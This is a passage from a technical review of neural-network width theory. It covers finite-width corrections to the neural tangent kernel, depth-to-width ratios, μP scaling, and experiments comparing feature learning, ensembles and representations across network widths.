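Chen and colleagues assume that no two training inputs are orthogonal and that no input has equally large inner products with two others, which holds with probability one for data from a continuous distribution. The activation function must be smooth and satisfy a condition that excludes degenerate cases. Sigmoid, tanh and SiLU (a smooth relative of the ReLU) qualify, but the ReLU and linear activations do not. Because the theorem does not cover linear activations, it is compatible with the collapse to a single direction in the linear transfer model.

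Experiments tested the result on networks with three hidden layers and widths from 8 to 4,096, trained on ten CIFAR-10 images. Under the standard and NTK rules, the first-layer representations stayed diverse but hardly moved in wide networks. With a $1/N$ factor in every layer after the first, the representations moved but collapsed toward each other. They both moved and stayed diverse only under μP, although with tanh the diversity declined somewhat as the width increased.

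The paper describes such representations as rich, but linear independence is a weak property. It means that any labels on the training set, even shuffled ones, can be fit by some readout, and a wide random network already has this property. Performance on new data depends on which directions of the representation are large and whether the target lies along them, and the theorem does not establish either.

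## Feature learning as a finite-width correction to the kernel limit

Some theorists account for changing representations while keeping the $1/\sqrt N$ rule. The neural tangent kernel then stays fixed only in the infinite-width limit. At any finite width it drifts during training, and theorists can calculate the effect by expanding the network's behavior in powers of $1/N$. The first term is the kernel limit, and each later term is a *finite-width correction*. Physicists treat interacting particles the same way, starting from a system they can solve exactly and adding small corrections.

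### Why the kernel drifts by $1/N$

In the two-layer network, each preactivation shifts by about $N^{-1/2}$, so one might expect the kernel to shift by as much. It shifts by less. To first order, a gradient step on $x$ changes the corresponding entry of the feature kernel by

$$\delta\Phi(x,x) \approx \frac{2}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \varphi(h_i)\varphi'(h_i)\,\delta h_i = \frac{2\eta e}{N^{3/2}}\sum_{i=1}^N a_i\,\varphi(h_i)\,\varphi'(h_i)^2.$$

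The output weights $a_i$ have random signs, so the last sum is only about $\sqrt N$ and the change is about $1/N$. The second-order terms contain $(\delta h_i)^2$ and do not cancel, but each is already of size $1/N$.

Dyer and Gur-Ari (2019), in *Asymptotics of Wide Networks from Feynman Diagrams*, extended this counting to deep networks, using diagrams from particle physics to track which random weights pair up in an average. They conjectured a general counting rule and proved it for linear networks and two nonlinear cases. For the average that drives the kernel's drift, the rule gives an exponent of $-1$ in the width $N$. Simulations with three hidden layers gave $-0.98$ for linear, $-1.03$ for ReLU and $-1.01$ for tanh networks. Huang and Yau (2019), in *Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks and Neural Tangent Hierarchy*, proved the $1/N$ rate for deep networks with smooth activation functions,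 up to logarithmic factors.

### A hierarchy of kernels and where to cut it

To follow the drift, start with $O_1 = f$ and $O_2 = K$, and define each further kernel from the one before:

$$O_{s+1}(x_1,\dots,x_{s+1}) = \nabla O_s(x_1,\dots,x_s)\cdot\nabla f(x_{s+1}).$$

By the chain rule,

$$\frac{dO_s}{dt} = \sum_j O_{s+1}(x_1,\dots,x_s,x_j)\,e_j .$$

The output changes at a rate set by $K$, $K$ changes at a rate set by $O_3$, and so on without end. $O_3$ measures how much correcting the error on one example changes the kernel between two other inputs. It is built from what *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (Roberts and Yaida, 2021) calls the differential of the NTK.

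The equations are useful because the higher-order kernels are smaller. At initialization, $O_3$ and $O_4$ are of order $1/N$, while $O_5$ and $O_6$ are of order $1/N^2$. To order $1/N$, one can therefore set $O_5$ to zero, which makes $O_4$ constant. Integrating the remaining equations then gives explicit formulas for the kernel and the output throughout training. Dyer and Gur-Ari compared these formulas with networks learning to separate two classes of MNIST digits from 20 images, and the predicted curves followed the measured ones.

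The linear network with a single input number, used earlier for the mean-field limit, shows the whole pattern. Under the $1/\sqrt N$ rule its output is $mx$ with $m = N^{-1/2}\sum_i a_iw_i$, and the target is $y=x$. At $x=1$ the kernels are

$$K = \frac1N\sum_i (a_i^2+w_i^2), \qquad O_3 = \frac{4m}{N}, \qquad O_4 = \frac{4K}{N}, \qquad O_5 = \frac{16m}{N^2}.$$

Here the equations for $m$ and $K$ can be solved without cutting anything off:

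$$\frac{dm}{dt} = (1-m)K, \quad \frac{dK}{dt} = (1-m)\frac{4m}{N} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad K^2 = K_0^2 + \frac{4m^2}{N}$$

if the output starts at zero. With $K_0 = 2$, the kernel ends at $2\sqrt{1+1/N}$, which is close to $2 + 1/N$. For 100 neurons it rises from 2 to 2.01, and the first-order formula is off by less than 0.0001.

For general networks the guarantee is weaker. Huang and Yau bound the error from cutting off the hierarchy, but the bound grows with training time, and the theorem stops applying after a time of order $\sqrt N$ or sooner, depending on the data. The theorem also requires every small set of training inputs to be linearly independent. Because the hierarchy uses repeated derivatives of the activation function, the theorem excludes the ReLU but covers smooth approximations to it.

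### Depth divided by width

These results assume a fixed number of layers. In a deep network of depth $L$, the small parameter is $L/N$, because each layer adds an error of order $1/N$.

Consider the squared length of a ReLU network's hidden representation before training, divided by $N$. Given one layer, the preactivations in the next are independent Gaussians, so the new squared length is the old one times an average of $N$ independent terms. With the usual initial variance, each term is $2\,\text{ReLU}(g)^2$ for a standard Gaussian $g$, which has mean 1 and variance 5. Each layer thus multiplies the squared length by a random factor with mean 1 and variance $5/N$. After $L$ layers the mean is unchanged, but the mean of the square has grown by

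$$\Big(1+\frac5N\Big)^L \approx e^{5L/N}.$$

In *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, Hanin and Nica (2019) proved that the relative fluctuations of a ReLU network's NTK grow exponentially with the ratio of depth $L$ to width $N$. If depth and width grow together, the kernel therefore stays random even in an infinitely large network. They also showed that in the first training update, at a fixed learning rate, the kernel's relative change on a single example grows as $L^2/(ND)$ times $e^{5L/N}$, where $D$ is the input dimension. Deeper networks need a learning rate of order $1/L$ to keep the output stable, so for a given input dimension the change depends only on $L/N$.

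For width 1,000 the numbers are:

| Depth $L$ | $L/N$ | $5L/N$ | Spread of the squared length, relative to its mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 23% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 80% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 5 | 1,200% |

Roberts and Yaida organize their book around the ratio $L/N$. When it is close to zero, neurons hardly interact and the kernel limit is a decent description. When it is small but not negligible, representations change during training and the first correction describes the trained network well. When it is large, networks behave chaotically and vary so much between random initializations that no simple theory describes them. In the table, a ReLU network with a ratio of one already behaves this way. Hanin and Nica had conjectured that in the middle range a network is stable enough to train and flexible enough to learn from its data.

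The factor in front of $L/N$ depends on the activation function. Roberts and Yaida call it $\nu$ and find 5 for the ReLU, 2 for linear networks and 2/3 for tanh. They use it to estimate the best depth for a given width, taking as their criterion the statistical dependence between two groups of neurons in the final layer before training. For two single neurons this dependence, measured as mutual information, is

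$$\frac{1}{8}\Big(\frac{\nu L}{N}\Big)^2 - \frac{13}{24}\Big(\frac{\nu L}{N}\Big)^3 + \dots$$

The mutual information between two halves of a layer rises with depth and then falls. For a final layer of ten neurons, it peaks at a depth-to-width ratio of 0.016 for ReLU networks and 0.12 for tanh networks, or 16 and 120 layers at width 1,000. These ratios are rough guides to architecture at best, because the criterion involves neither a task nor a test error.

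The formula also provides a check on the expansion. In a ReLU network of width 1,000, the second term is 22% of the first at depth 10 and more than twice the first at depth 100, so for this quantity in a plain ReLU network, the expansion is already unreliable at a depth-to-width ratio of 0.1. The expansion works better for other quantities. In *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams*, Guillen, Misof and Gerken (2025) computed the first correction to the statistics of the NTK for arbitrary inputs and found that it matched randomly sampled networks down to widths of about 20.

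### How the scaling rule decides which theory applies

In this account, representations change because the width is finite, and the change vanishes as the network gets wider at fixed depth. Under μP, representations still change at infinite width, and a real network's finite width only adds fluctuations around that limit.

Yaida (2022), in *Meta-Principled Family of Hyperparameter Scaling Strategies*, connected the two with a single number $s$, which runs from 0 for the NTK rule to 1 for μP. (It is twice the exponent in Karkada's analysis, and Yaida credits Yang and Hu with an earlier description of the same family.) The leading change in the kernel is then proportional to

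$$g = \frac{L}{N^{1-s}}.$$

For ten layers:

| Scaling rule | $g$ at width 1,000 | $g$ at width 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| NTK, $s=0$ | 0.01 | 0.00001 |
| Halfway, $s=1/2$ | 0.32 | 0.01 |
| μP, $s=1$ | 10 | 10 |

At fixed depth, only μP keeps $g$ from vanishing as the width $N$ grows. The other members of the family also keep learning features if the depth grows as $N^{1-s}$. Under the NTK rule ($s=0$), the depth doubles whenever the width doubles. Halfway between the NTK rule and μP ($s=1/2$), the depth grows tenfold when the width grows a hundredfold.

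The cost of μP is that $g$ is not small, so no term in the series is negligible. In the solvable example, Yaida's family corresponds to a richness multiplier of $\alpha = N^{(1-s)/2}$, and the kernel ends at $2\sqrt{1+1/\alpha^2}$. The first-order formula gives $2+1/\alpha^2$:

| Richness multiplier $\alpha$ | Final kernel, exact | Final kernel, first correction only |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (the $1/\sqrt N$ rule with 100 neurons) | 2.01 | 2.01 |
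| 1 (the mean-field rule) | 2.83 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 20.1 | 102 |

For $\alpha$ below 1 the series diverges, so adding terms makes the approximation worse. Dynamical mean-field theory avoids this because it solves for the kernels self-consistently instead of expanding around their initial values.

A newer line of work takes depth and width to infinity together under the NTK rule. The activation functions must then become closer to linear as the network grows, for example a ReLU variant whose two slopes both differ from 1 by about $1/\sqrt N$. Li's *Feature Learning in the Proportional Depth-Width Limit* derives equations for one training step in this limit. The feature kernel moves by an amount that does not vanish, even though the weight updates are too small to count as maximal in the μP sense. Li therefore proposes defining feature learning by whether kernels move. Preliminary experiments suggest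 that tuned hyperparameters transfer between network sizes in this limit, as they do under μP, but the theory does not yet cover a second training step.

### GPT-3 in the formula

Training changes networks by far more than a few percent, as Yang and Hu's word embeddings and Vyas and colleagues' convolutional network show. Yet GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 96 layers and a hidden state of 12,288 dimensions, which gives it a depth-to-width ratio of 0.008. Taken at face value, that ratio means the first correction should be accurate and training should change the kernel by a few percent at most.

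The mismatch is compatible with the expansion because $L/N$ is only one factor in the correction. The formula for the kernel's drift also contains integrals over training time and sums over training examples. These sums can have many terms, since GPT-3, for example, was trained on about 300 billion tokens. Even in the solvable example, the drift depends on $m^2/N$, so a target ten times larger has the same effect as a hundredfold reduction in width. A small $L/N$ is good evidence that a freshly initialized network is close to its infinite-width description, but it does not show that training moves the network only slightly or that the first correction is enough.

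Residual connections change the ratio as well. In a transformer, each block adds its output to the hidden state instead of replacing it. Roberts and Yaida analyze fully connected networks in which the next state is $c$ times the current one plus the block's output, with the weights scaled to keep the total variance constant. For the ReLU, the factor $\nu$ drops from 5 to

$$\nu(c) = (1-c^2)(5-c^2).$$

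If each of $L$ blocks supplies a share $1/L$ of the variance, then $1-c^2 = 1/L$ and the expansion parameter $\nu L/N$ becomes about $4/N$, which doesn't depend on depth. With GPT-3's dimensions, the parameter falls from 0.039 to 0.0003, which makes the observed changes even harder to attribute to a small finite-width effect. This estimate is only a rough guide, because transformers use $c=1$ and control the size of the state with normalization layers. *Asymptotics of Wide Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) extends the diagram method to convolutions and skip connections, but it too concerns how corrections scale with width.

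It is also unclear which width belongs in the formula, because the theory assumes fully connected layers of equal width. Each of GPT-3's attention heads has only 128 dimensions, and dividing the model's 96 layers by 128 gives 0.75.

### The dispute over where the corrections apply

In 2022 jylin04, a user of the forum LessWrong, summarized Roberts and Yaida's book and argued that it mattered for AI safety. A commenter objected that the book's results concern networks trained under a poorly chosen scaling rule and that μP is better. The commenter later added that the book's expansion is accurate only near the kernel limit, so its predictions improve as the network loses its ability to learn representations.

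Roberts and Yaida replied in the same thread that every real network has finite width and learns features under either rule, and that the NTK rule is close to common practice. They argued that practical networks up to GPT-3 perform well at ratios between about 0.01 and 0.1, where the neglected terms should be of the order of the ratio squared. They also noted that a larger ratio is not always better, because differences between random initializations grow with depth under both rules. They added that even someone who rejects the NTK rule could learn general principles from a solvable model of representation learning, whereas μP is in the regime where their methods fail.

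They are right that finite networks learn features under both rules, which the commenter did not dispute. The argument from small ratios is weaker because it leaves out the constants and the effects of long training. The claim about common practice also needs qualifying. *On the infinite width limit of neural networks with a standard parameterization* (2020) shows that the kernel of the standard parametrization diverges as width grows, and that the NTK rule does not reproduce some properties of ordinary finite networks, such as how training depends on the relative widths of layers. A standard network may resemble an NTK network at one width but behave differently when scaled up.

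The objection therefore holds for strongly rich training, as the last row of the $\alpha$ table shows, but the expansion can still be useful. At $\alpha = 1$ the first correction overestimates the final kernel by only 6%, although the kernel has grown by 41%. A few terms can thus give a reasonable answer even when representations change substantially, but nobody has shown that this holds for large trained models. Opinion has since leaned toward the mean-field limit. In a 2026 discussion under the post *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, one admirer of the book praised it for modernizing the NTK approach but guessed that mean-field theory is the more relevant description.

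### Effective features and interpretability

What attracted jylin04 was an explicit formula for the function that a finite network has learned by the end of training. In the kernel limit the network performs linear regression on fixed quantities, the derivatives of the output with respect to each weight. At the next order these derivatives move as well:

$$\nabla f(x;\theta) \approx \nabla f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla^2 f(x;\theta_0)\,(\theta-\theta_0).$$

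The network still performs a kind of regression, but on quantities that adapt to the data. The post calls these quantities effective features. One could study them the way interpretability researchers study neurons, by searching for the inputs that activate each one most strongly.

Each weight has one effective feature, so GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. jylin04 acknowledged this and suggested starting with very small models or well-chosen combinations. An effective feature also need not be interpretable.

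Circuits are harder to explain with this theory because their later components build on earlier ones, as when a curve detector feeds a circle detector. The regression formula treats all effective features alike, with no such ordering. jylin04 asked whether the theory could be extended to transformers and then used to describe a circuit that researchers already understand, such as one for modular arithmetic.

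The first correction also keeps the distribution of neurons nearly Gaussian, with weak dependence between them. It therefore cannot describe the three clusters of weight vectors that formed in the student network Chizat and colleagues trained in the rich regime.

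## The same network trained at many widths

If feature-learning networks approach a common limit as they widen, two wide networks of different widths should resemble each other in more than their final accuracy. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues tested this in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023) by training the same architectures at many widths on image and language tasks. They found close agreement at widths that people use in practice, but the agreement weakened on harder tasks and with longer training.

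### How wide is wide enough

The image models were ResNet-18s, which are convolutional networks with residual connections. They were trained on CIFAR-5m, a set of five million synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10, and on about a million ImageNet photographs. The language models were four-layer transformers that filled in hidden words in Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and larger GPT-2-style models trained on web text from the C4 dataset. All of them used μP. Width was the number of channels in the ResNets and the dimension of the residual stream in the transformers. Most runs were *online*, meaning the network saw each example only once and could not memorize it. The ImageNet runs used heavy random alterations of the images for the same purpose.

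The loss curves nearly coincided above the following widths:

| Task | Length of training | Sufficient width |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m | one pass | 128 |
| ImageNet | four passes | about 512 |
| Wikitext-103 | one pass | about 4,000 |

The largest of these is about a third of GPT-3's width. On C4, the curves matched early in training and then separated, with the separation coming later for wider models.

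Vyas and colleagues used the widest network as a stand-in for the infinite one. As width grew, the results approached those of the widest network, and the differences between successive widths shrank. This doesn't prove that a limit exists, because shrinking steps can still add up without bound, as in $1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots$. They therefore also fitted the late losses on ImageNet and Wikitext-103 with the formula $CN^{-\beta}+D$, where $N$ is the width and $D$ is the loss at infinite width. The fits were excellent, which is good evidence for a finite limit.

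### What agreed besides the loss

Two networks can have the same average loss but make different mistakes. Vyas and colleagues therefore tracked the score each network gave to the correct answer on individual test inputs. These scores also converged as width grew, for both images and hidden words.

DMFT predicts that all neurons in a layer are independent draws from one distribution, which can be tested by comparing histograms of preactivations across widths. In the last block of the CIFAR-5m ResNets, the histogram was Gaussian before training and clearly non-Gaussian afterwards, with nearly the same shape at every width. This is the most informative of the comparisons because it concerns the distribution of neurons, and neither the kernel limit nor a small correction to it allows such a change of shape. In the transformers, the histograms stayed close to Gaussian and changed mainly in mean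 and spread, so the test was weaker. A histogram for one input also does not show whether the same neurons respond to another input.

The feature kernels also agreed across widths, as did the transformers' attention matrices, which record how much each token position draws on the others. Agreement between kernels means little by itself, because wide networks' kernels already agree before training. But in ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, the last layer's kernel had hardly any structure at initialization and clear structure after training. Networks of different widths shared this learned structure.

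On CIFAR-5m, *sharpness*, the largest curvature of the loss in any direction, was also consistent across large widths. It rose during training to a plateau and then fluctuated around it. With a high learning rate and small batches, even the individual jumps in the early loss curve lined up across these widths.

These results depend on the scaling rule. Vyas and colleagues set up convolutional networks so that the μP and NTK versions were identical at width 128. As width increased, the NTK versions trained more slowly and their kernels aligned less with the labels, while the μP versions changed little. In the standard parametrization, a fixed learning rate became too high for the widest transformers, and their loss stayed flat.

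### Variance and the bias of narrow networks

Finite networks deviate from the limit in two ways. Their outputs depend on the random initial weights, with a variance that falls as $1/N$. Averaging the outputs of several independently initialized networks, an *ensemble*, removes this variance. But the average over a very large ensemble of narrow networks still differs from the output of an infinitely wide one. Vyas and colleagues call this remaining gap the *bias* of narrower width. If $\bar f_N$ is the average output at width $N$ and $y$ the target, an ensemble of $E$ networks has an expected squared error of

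$$(y-\bar f_N)^2 + \frac{\text{Var}(f_N)}{E}.$$

The linear network with a single input, used earlier for the mean-field limit, shows both effects. Its output at $x=1$ is $m$, the average of $aw$ over the neurons, and its target is 1. The initial weights affect $m$ only through the averages of $(a+w)^2/2$ and $(a-w)^2/2$. Each average is exactly 1 in an infinite network and varies by about $\sqrt{2/N}$ in a network of $N$ neurons, or 14% at 100 neurons.

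Suppose training stops at time $t=\tfrac12$, when the infinite network has reached $m=0.662$. Solving the equations of motion for slightly different starting values gives, to leading order,

$$\bar m_N \approx 0.662 - \frac{0.37}{N}, \qquad \text{Var}(m_N) \approx \frac{0.29}{N}.$$

The average output is lower because good and bad luck do not cancel. If the average of $(a+w)^2/2$ starts 10% higher, the output at $t=\tfrac12$ rises by 0.036, but if it starts 10% lower, the output falls by 0.040. Narrow networks therefore learn more slowly on average. In thousandths, the squared error exceeds that of the infinite network by:

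| Networks | Bias | Variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One with 100 neurons | 2.5 | 2.9 | 5.4 |
| Four with 100 neurons, averaged | 2.5 | 0.7 | 3.2 |
| Unlimited number with 100 neurons, averaged | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| One with 400 neurons | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.3 |

An average of four 100-neuron networks has the same number of weights and the same variance as one 400-neuron network, but four times the bias, so the single wide network performs better.

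Vyas and colleagues found that, in online training, narrow networks had much more bias than variance, and single wide networks outperformed ensembles of narrow ones. The bias was larger on harder tasks. On ImageNet, ensembling more than three networks hardly improved performance further.

### Fluctuations around the feature-learning limit

The corrections in the previous section start from the kernel limit. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2023), in *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations*, start from the feature-learning limit instead. Let $q$ stand for the whole list of kernels and predictions over the course of training. Across random initial weights, its probability has the form

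$$p(q) \propto e^{N S(q)},$$

where $S$ is the same function at every width. As $N$ grows, the distribution becomes concentrated around a single value $q_\infty$, the DMFT solution. Close to $q_\infty$, $S$ is approximately quadratic, so $q$ has a Gaussian distribution with covariance $\Sigma/N$, where $\Sigma$ depends on the curvature of $S$. This gives the variance. The cubic terms of $S$ make the distribution slightly lopsided and shift the average of $q$, also by an amount of order $1/N$, and this gives the bias. The strength of feature learning is already part of $S$, so the expansion does not require it to be small.

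Computing $\Sigma$ requires knowing how much each kernel would fluctuate if everything else were fixed, and how a fluctuation in one quantity spreads to the others through the layers and the prediction errors. For two-layer networks learning a single example, the calculated variances closely matched simulations. Richer training reduced the final variance of predictions on a new input, so rich networks were closer to their infinite-width limit than lazier ones. The agreement also held at high learning rates, since the variance kept falling even after the kernel had begun to oscillate at the edge of stability.

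How wide a network must be for the first-order formula to hold depends on the amount of data. In a two-layer linear network of width $N$ trained on $P$ examples, the bias is of order $1/N$, but the variance is of order $P/N$ because each example contributes its own fluctuation. The formula fails once $P$ is comparable to $N$, so at width 10,000 it works well with 100 examples but not with 10,000. With online data, the input dimension takes the place of $P$.

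Bordelon and Pehlevan also trained six-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, eight at each width. Narrow networks learned more slowly even after averaging over the eight. The fitted learning rate of the ensemble changed in proportion to $1/N$ at large widths, and the fit needed a further term below about 100 channels. When they rescaled time to compensate for the different rates, the ensembles' training curves coincided, so the bias in this experiment was mostly a delay in learning.

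Vyas and colleagues used the neural tangent kernel to look for the cause of the delay. They found that narrow networks learn more slowly because more of the target lies along eigenfunctions with small eigenvalues, not because the eigenvalues themselves are smaller. In lazily trained three-layer networks, averaging over initializations gave almost the same eigenvalues at every width, but narrow networks had more of the target in the slowly learned eigenfunctions. Kernels extracted from the trained CIFAR-5m ResNets showed the same pattern.

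### When training is too long for the limit

A small difference in the kernel has a growing effect because it acts throughout training. If the error decays as $e^{-Kt}$ and a narrow network's $K$ is 1% too low, the network's remaining error is 1% too large at $Kt=1$ and 10% too large at $Kt=10$. This hardly matters on a simple task, because almost no error remains by then, but it matters more on a hard task, because there are always some parts that the network is only beginning to learn.

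The $1/N$ expansion predicts that the excess loss falls with an exponent of $\beta = 1$ on every task. Late in training, Vyas and colleagues fitted exponents that differed between tasks and were clearly not 1. *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) reproduces this behaviour in a randomly projected linear model. In this model, finite-size effects follow a universal rule early in training, then accumulate, and their exponents come to depend on the structure of the data. Ensembling again helps less than increasing the model's size. Vyas and colleagues accordingly limit their conclusion to a fixed training time. Some width is enough for any given number of steps, but the required width grows with the number of steps.

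Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon (2026), in *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks*, examine how large the width must be relative to the input dimension, the batch size and the number of training steps. They call a network *super-wide* if its width goes to infinity while the other three stay fixed. Their evidence comes from the singular values of a weight matrix, the factors by which it stretches different directions. In a random matrix, these values form a continuous band of known shape. A gradient step on one example changes the matrix along only one direction. If there are few such changes relative to the width, the band keeps its shape and training produces a handful of values outside it.

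Lauditi and colleagues saw this pattern in μP ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 for thousands of steps, at widths from 256 to 2,048. The separate values moved in similar ways at every width. These networks do not literally meet the condition for being super-wide, because thousands of batches contain far more examples than the network has channels. The pattern can still appear because successive updates mostly reuse the same few directions.

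Lauditi and colleagues did not find this pattern in language models. They trained six-layer GPT-style models with widths from 192 to 1,536 on four billion tokens of C4, and training reshaped the whole band. An ImageNet ResNet of width 256 also departed from the pattern, though less strongly. They suggest that the number of outputs explains the difference. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, but a language model chooses among about 50,000 tokens, many more than its width, so its updates use many directions. Their support for this explanation comes from a linear network after a single training step, so it remains a hypothesis about real language models.

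Deep linear networks can also be solved when width, input dimension and amount of data grow in proportion. Under μP, the leading singular values still develop almost identically at different widths, although the losses can differ. Part of what a network learns can therefore be the same across widths even when the rest differs.

Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, trained four-layer Llama-style transformers on WikiText-103 under μP, at widths up to 2,048. At each step they divided the fall in loss among the directions in which each weight matrix changed, and ranked the directions by their contribution. The top 60 accounted for most of the fall, and their contribution was nearly the same at every width. The remaining directions contributed more in wider models, mainly late in training. In two-layer networks on CIFAR-10, the top directions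 corresponded to easy examples and the rest to hard ones.

The split was clear with Adam but weaker with Muon, a newer optimizer that spreads each update over many directions. Even with Adam, the excess loss fell only as $N^{-0.52}$, so halving it takes almost four times the width. A theory of the infinite network may therefore describe the most common patterns that a language model learns but miss the rare ones, which may be the ones an interpretability researcher wants to explain.

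### Loss curves that collapse

Larger language models usually train for longer, so a limit with a fixed number of steps is not the most relevant one. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) let training time grow with model size. They trained transformers with widths from 768 to 2,048 under μP to predict chess moves and the pixels of CIFAR-5m images. They subtracted the estimated lowest achievable loss from each loss curve and divided both loss and training time by their final values. The curves for all sizes fell on top of each other. With a decaying learning rate, they differed by less than the curves from repeated runs of one model did.

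Part of the explanation is simple algebra. Suppose a model with $p$ parameters has the loss $L_0 + t^{-\mu} + p^{-\nu}$ after training for a time $t$, and that each model trains until the second term is $r$ times the third. At a fraction $\xi$ of the way through training, the rescaled loss is

$$\frac{r\,\xi^{-\mu}+1}{r+1},$$

which no longer contains $p$. For $r=1$ and $\mu=\tfrac12$, every model has 1.5 times its final excess loss a quarter of the way through.

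Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, found the same collapse in a family of language models with 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters, with depth and width increasing together. The curves collapsed only when all the models had the same number of training tokens per parameter and the same optimizer timescale, the fraction of training over which the optimizer averages its updates. Meta's Llama-2 models differ from one another in both, and their curves do not collapse.

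Collapse is evidence that models of different sizes make progress in proportion. It is much weaker evidence about representations, because any family of models with the right power laws would show collapse, whatever happened inside them. It does not even show that two models make similar predictions on the same input.

### Repeated data

Networks of different widths also stop agreeing when they see the same examples many times. Vyas and colleagues trained ResNets for many passes on 200,000 images from CIFAR-5m. Among the widest networks, the relative differences between widths disappeared on test images but not on training images. With 50,000 images, half of them wrongly labelled, some ensembles of narrow networks outperformed ensembles of wider ones.

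Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, report a related reversal in language models. They trained models repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens, with much stronger weight decay than usual. Extrapolating from the results, they projected a loss of 3.43 for a single model as its size grows without limit, and 3.34 for an ensemble of 300-million-parameter models as the number of models grows without limit. An ensemble of three such models already did better than the projected limit for a single model. They cite earlier theory as a possible explanation. In that theory, when any one of several features is enough to fit the data, a single network tends to learn only one of them, and differently initialized networks learn different ones.

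This is consistent with the online results. An ensemble removes only the variance, whereas a wider network can also reduce the error that all runs share, as *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) derives for a solvable model. The better use of computing power depends on which error is larger, and repeated data can make the variance the larger of the two. If differently initialized networks learn different features, one infinite-width solution cannot describe them all.

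### Whether representations match

Simon and colleagues review many reports that networks with different initializations, widths and architectures learn similar representations, sometimes down to individual neurons. However, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that increasing a model's width or depth can by itself raise common similarity scores. After they corrected for this by comparing each score with scores from random permutations, most of the apparent convergence in global geometry between different models disappeared, although the models still tended to agree on which inputs are close neighbours.

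This objection applies to one of the measures that Vyas and colleagues use, an alignment score between each network's kernel and the widest network's, but not to their histograms or single-input predictions. It also does not apply to a small experiment in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025), which trained classifiers with hidden widths from 16 to 256 and a two-dimensional final representation. Wider classifiers learned more similar representations across random initializations, and the number of dimensions cannot explain this because it was the same at every width.

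The agreement also covers the kernel that trained networks use to make predictions. In *σ Transfer*, Bergna, Ruiz Mazo and colleagues (2026) prove that a rescaled tangent kernel, computed after a fixed number of μP training steps, converges as width grows. They use this kernel to estimate how uncertain a network's predictions are. On handwritten digits, a setting chosen for these estimates at width 128 worked almost as well at width 4,096.

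The natural way to compare interpretable features across widths would be to train sparse autoencoders on networks of different widths, but autoencoders trained on the same network already differ, which limits what the comparison could show. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with 131,000 directions on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed, and only 30% of the directions matched. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) finds matches of 26% to 59% between autoencoders trained on different data, compared with at most 15% for principal components. A 30% match between two widths would therefore be no worse than the match between two autoencoders trained on a single network.

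Training one dictionary for several models avoids part of this problem. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one on four language models from different families, each with about a billion parameters. The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as separate autoencoders did, and descriptions of its directions carried over between models. In *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026), a shared dictionary activates 32 features for each input, and any two models share about 24 of them.

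These results make it plausible that models of different widths represent many of the same properties. They do not test the infinite-width limit, because the models differ in much more than width. SharedSAE's training objective also rewards agreement directly. Ognev and colleagues conclude only that a shared dictionary can be learned for the models they tried.

Even perfect agreement of this kind would not show that two networks compute their answers in the same way. Suppose two networks decide whether a number is even, and both have a layer that represents the number's last digit along some directions and its parity along another. Their feature kernels and answers can be identical, but the first network may use the parity direction while the second recomputes parity from the last digit. Deleting the parity direction would then break only the first network. Matching attention matrices would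 not rule out such differences either, because they show which positions a head draws on but not what information it passes along.

Comparing circuits across widths would require interventions. Neurons in networks of different widths don't correspond one to one, so an experimenter would have to find groups of neurons with similar responses, alter the matching group at each width and compare the effects on the output. Vyas and colleagues suggest that the feature-learning limit may help explain induction heads, the attention heads that continue a repeated sequence, but they compared activations, predictions and losses without intervening on any component.

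## Which regime large language models train in

The claim that a language model trains in the rich regime can mean that its developer used a certain scaling rule, that its representations moved during training, or that an infinitely wide feature-learning network would describe it well. These are not always true together. Representations can move even when the developer uses the standard parametrization, and even when no known infinite-width limit describes the network. They do move in pretraining, the long phase in which a model learns to predict text. Fine-tuning on a narrower task afterwards may be closer to linear. It is much less certain whether an infinite-width limit describes either phase.

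### The scaling rules developers use

Outsiders can't determine a model's parametrization from a single trained model, so they need documentation or code, and little of either is available for the best-known models. Blake, Eichenberg and colleagues (2024) note in *u-μP* that OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 lists the paper on tuning models with μP among its references without citing it directly, and that the code for the language model Grok contains multipliers of the kind μP uses. Both facts suggest the use of μP, but neither proves that developers used it to set the learning rates. The use of μP is better documented for open models. Several open training efforts have adopted it, and Chickering, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *GQA-μP* that it has been used to tune models with up to at least 13 billion parameters.

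Most developers seem to use the standard parametrization with one learning rate for all layers, which they tune again at each model size (Haas, Bordt and colleagues, 2025, *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*). Some tune many more values. Falcon-H1, a family of models with up to 34 billion parameters, has 35 separately tuned multipliers for learning rates, weight decay and activation sizes (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures*). Its developers tuned them for stable training and good performance rather than to obtain a consistent limit.

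Retuning at every size also produces a scaling rule, but an empirical one. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, fitted one to models with 550 million to 3 billion parameters:

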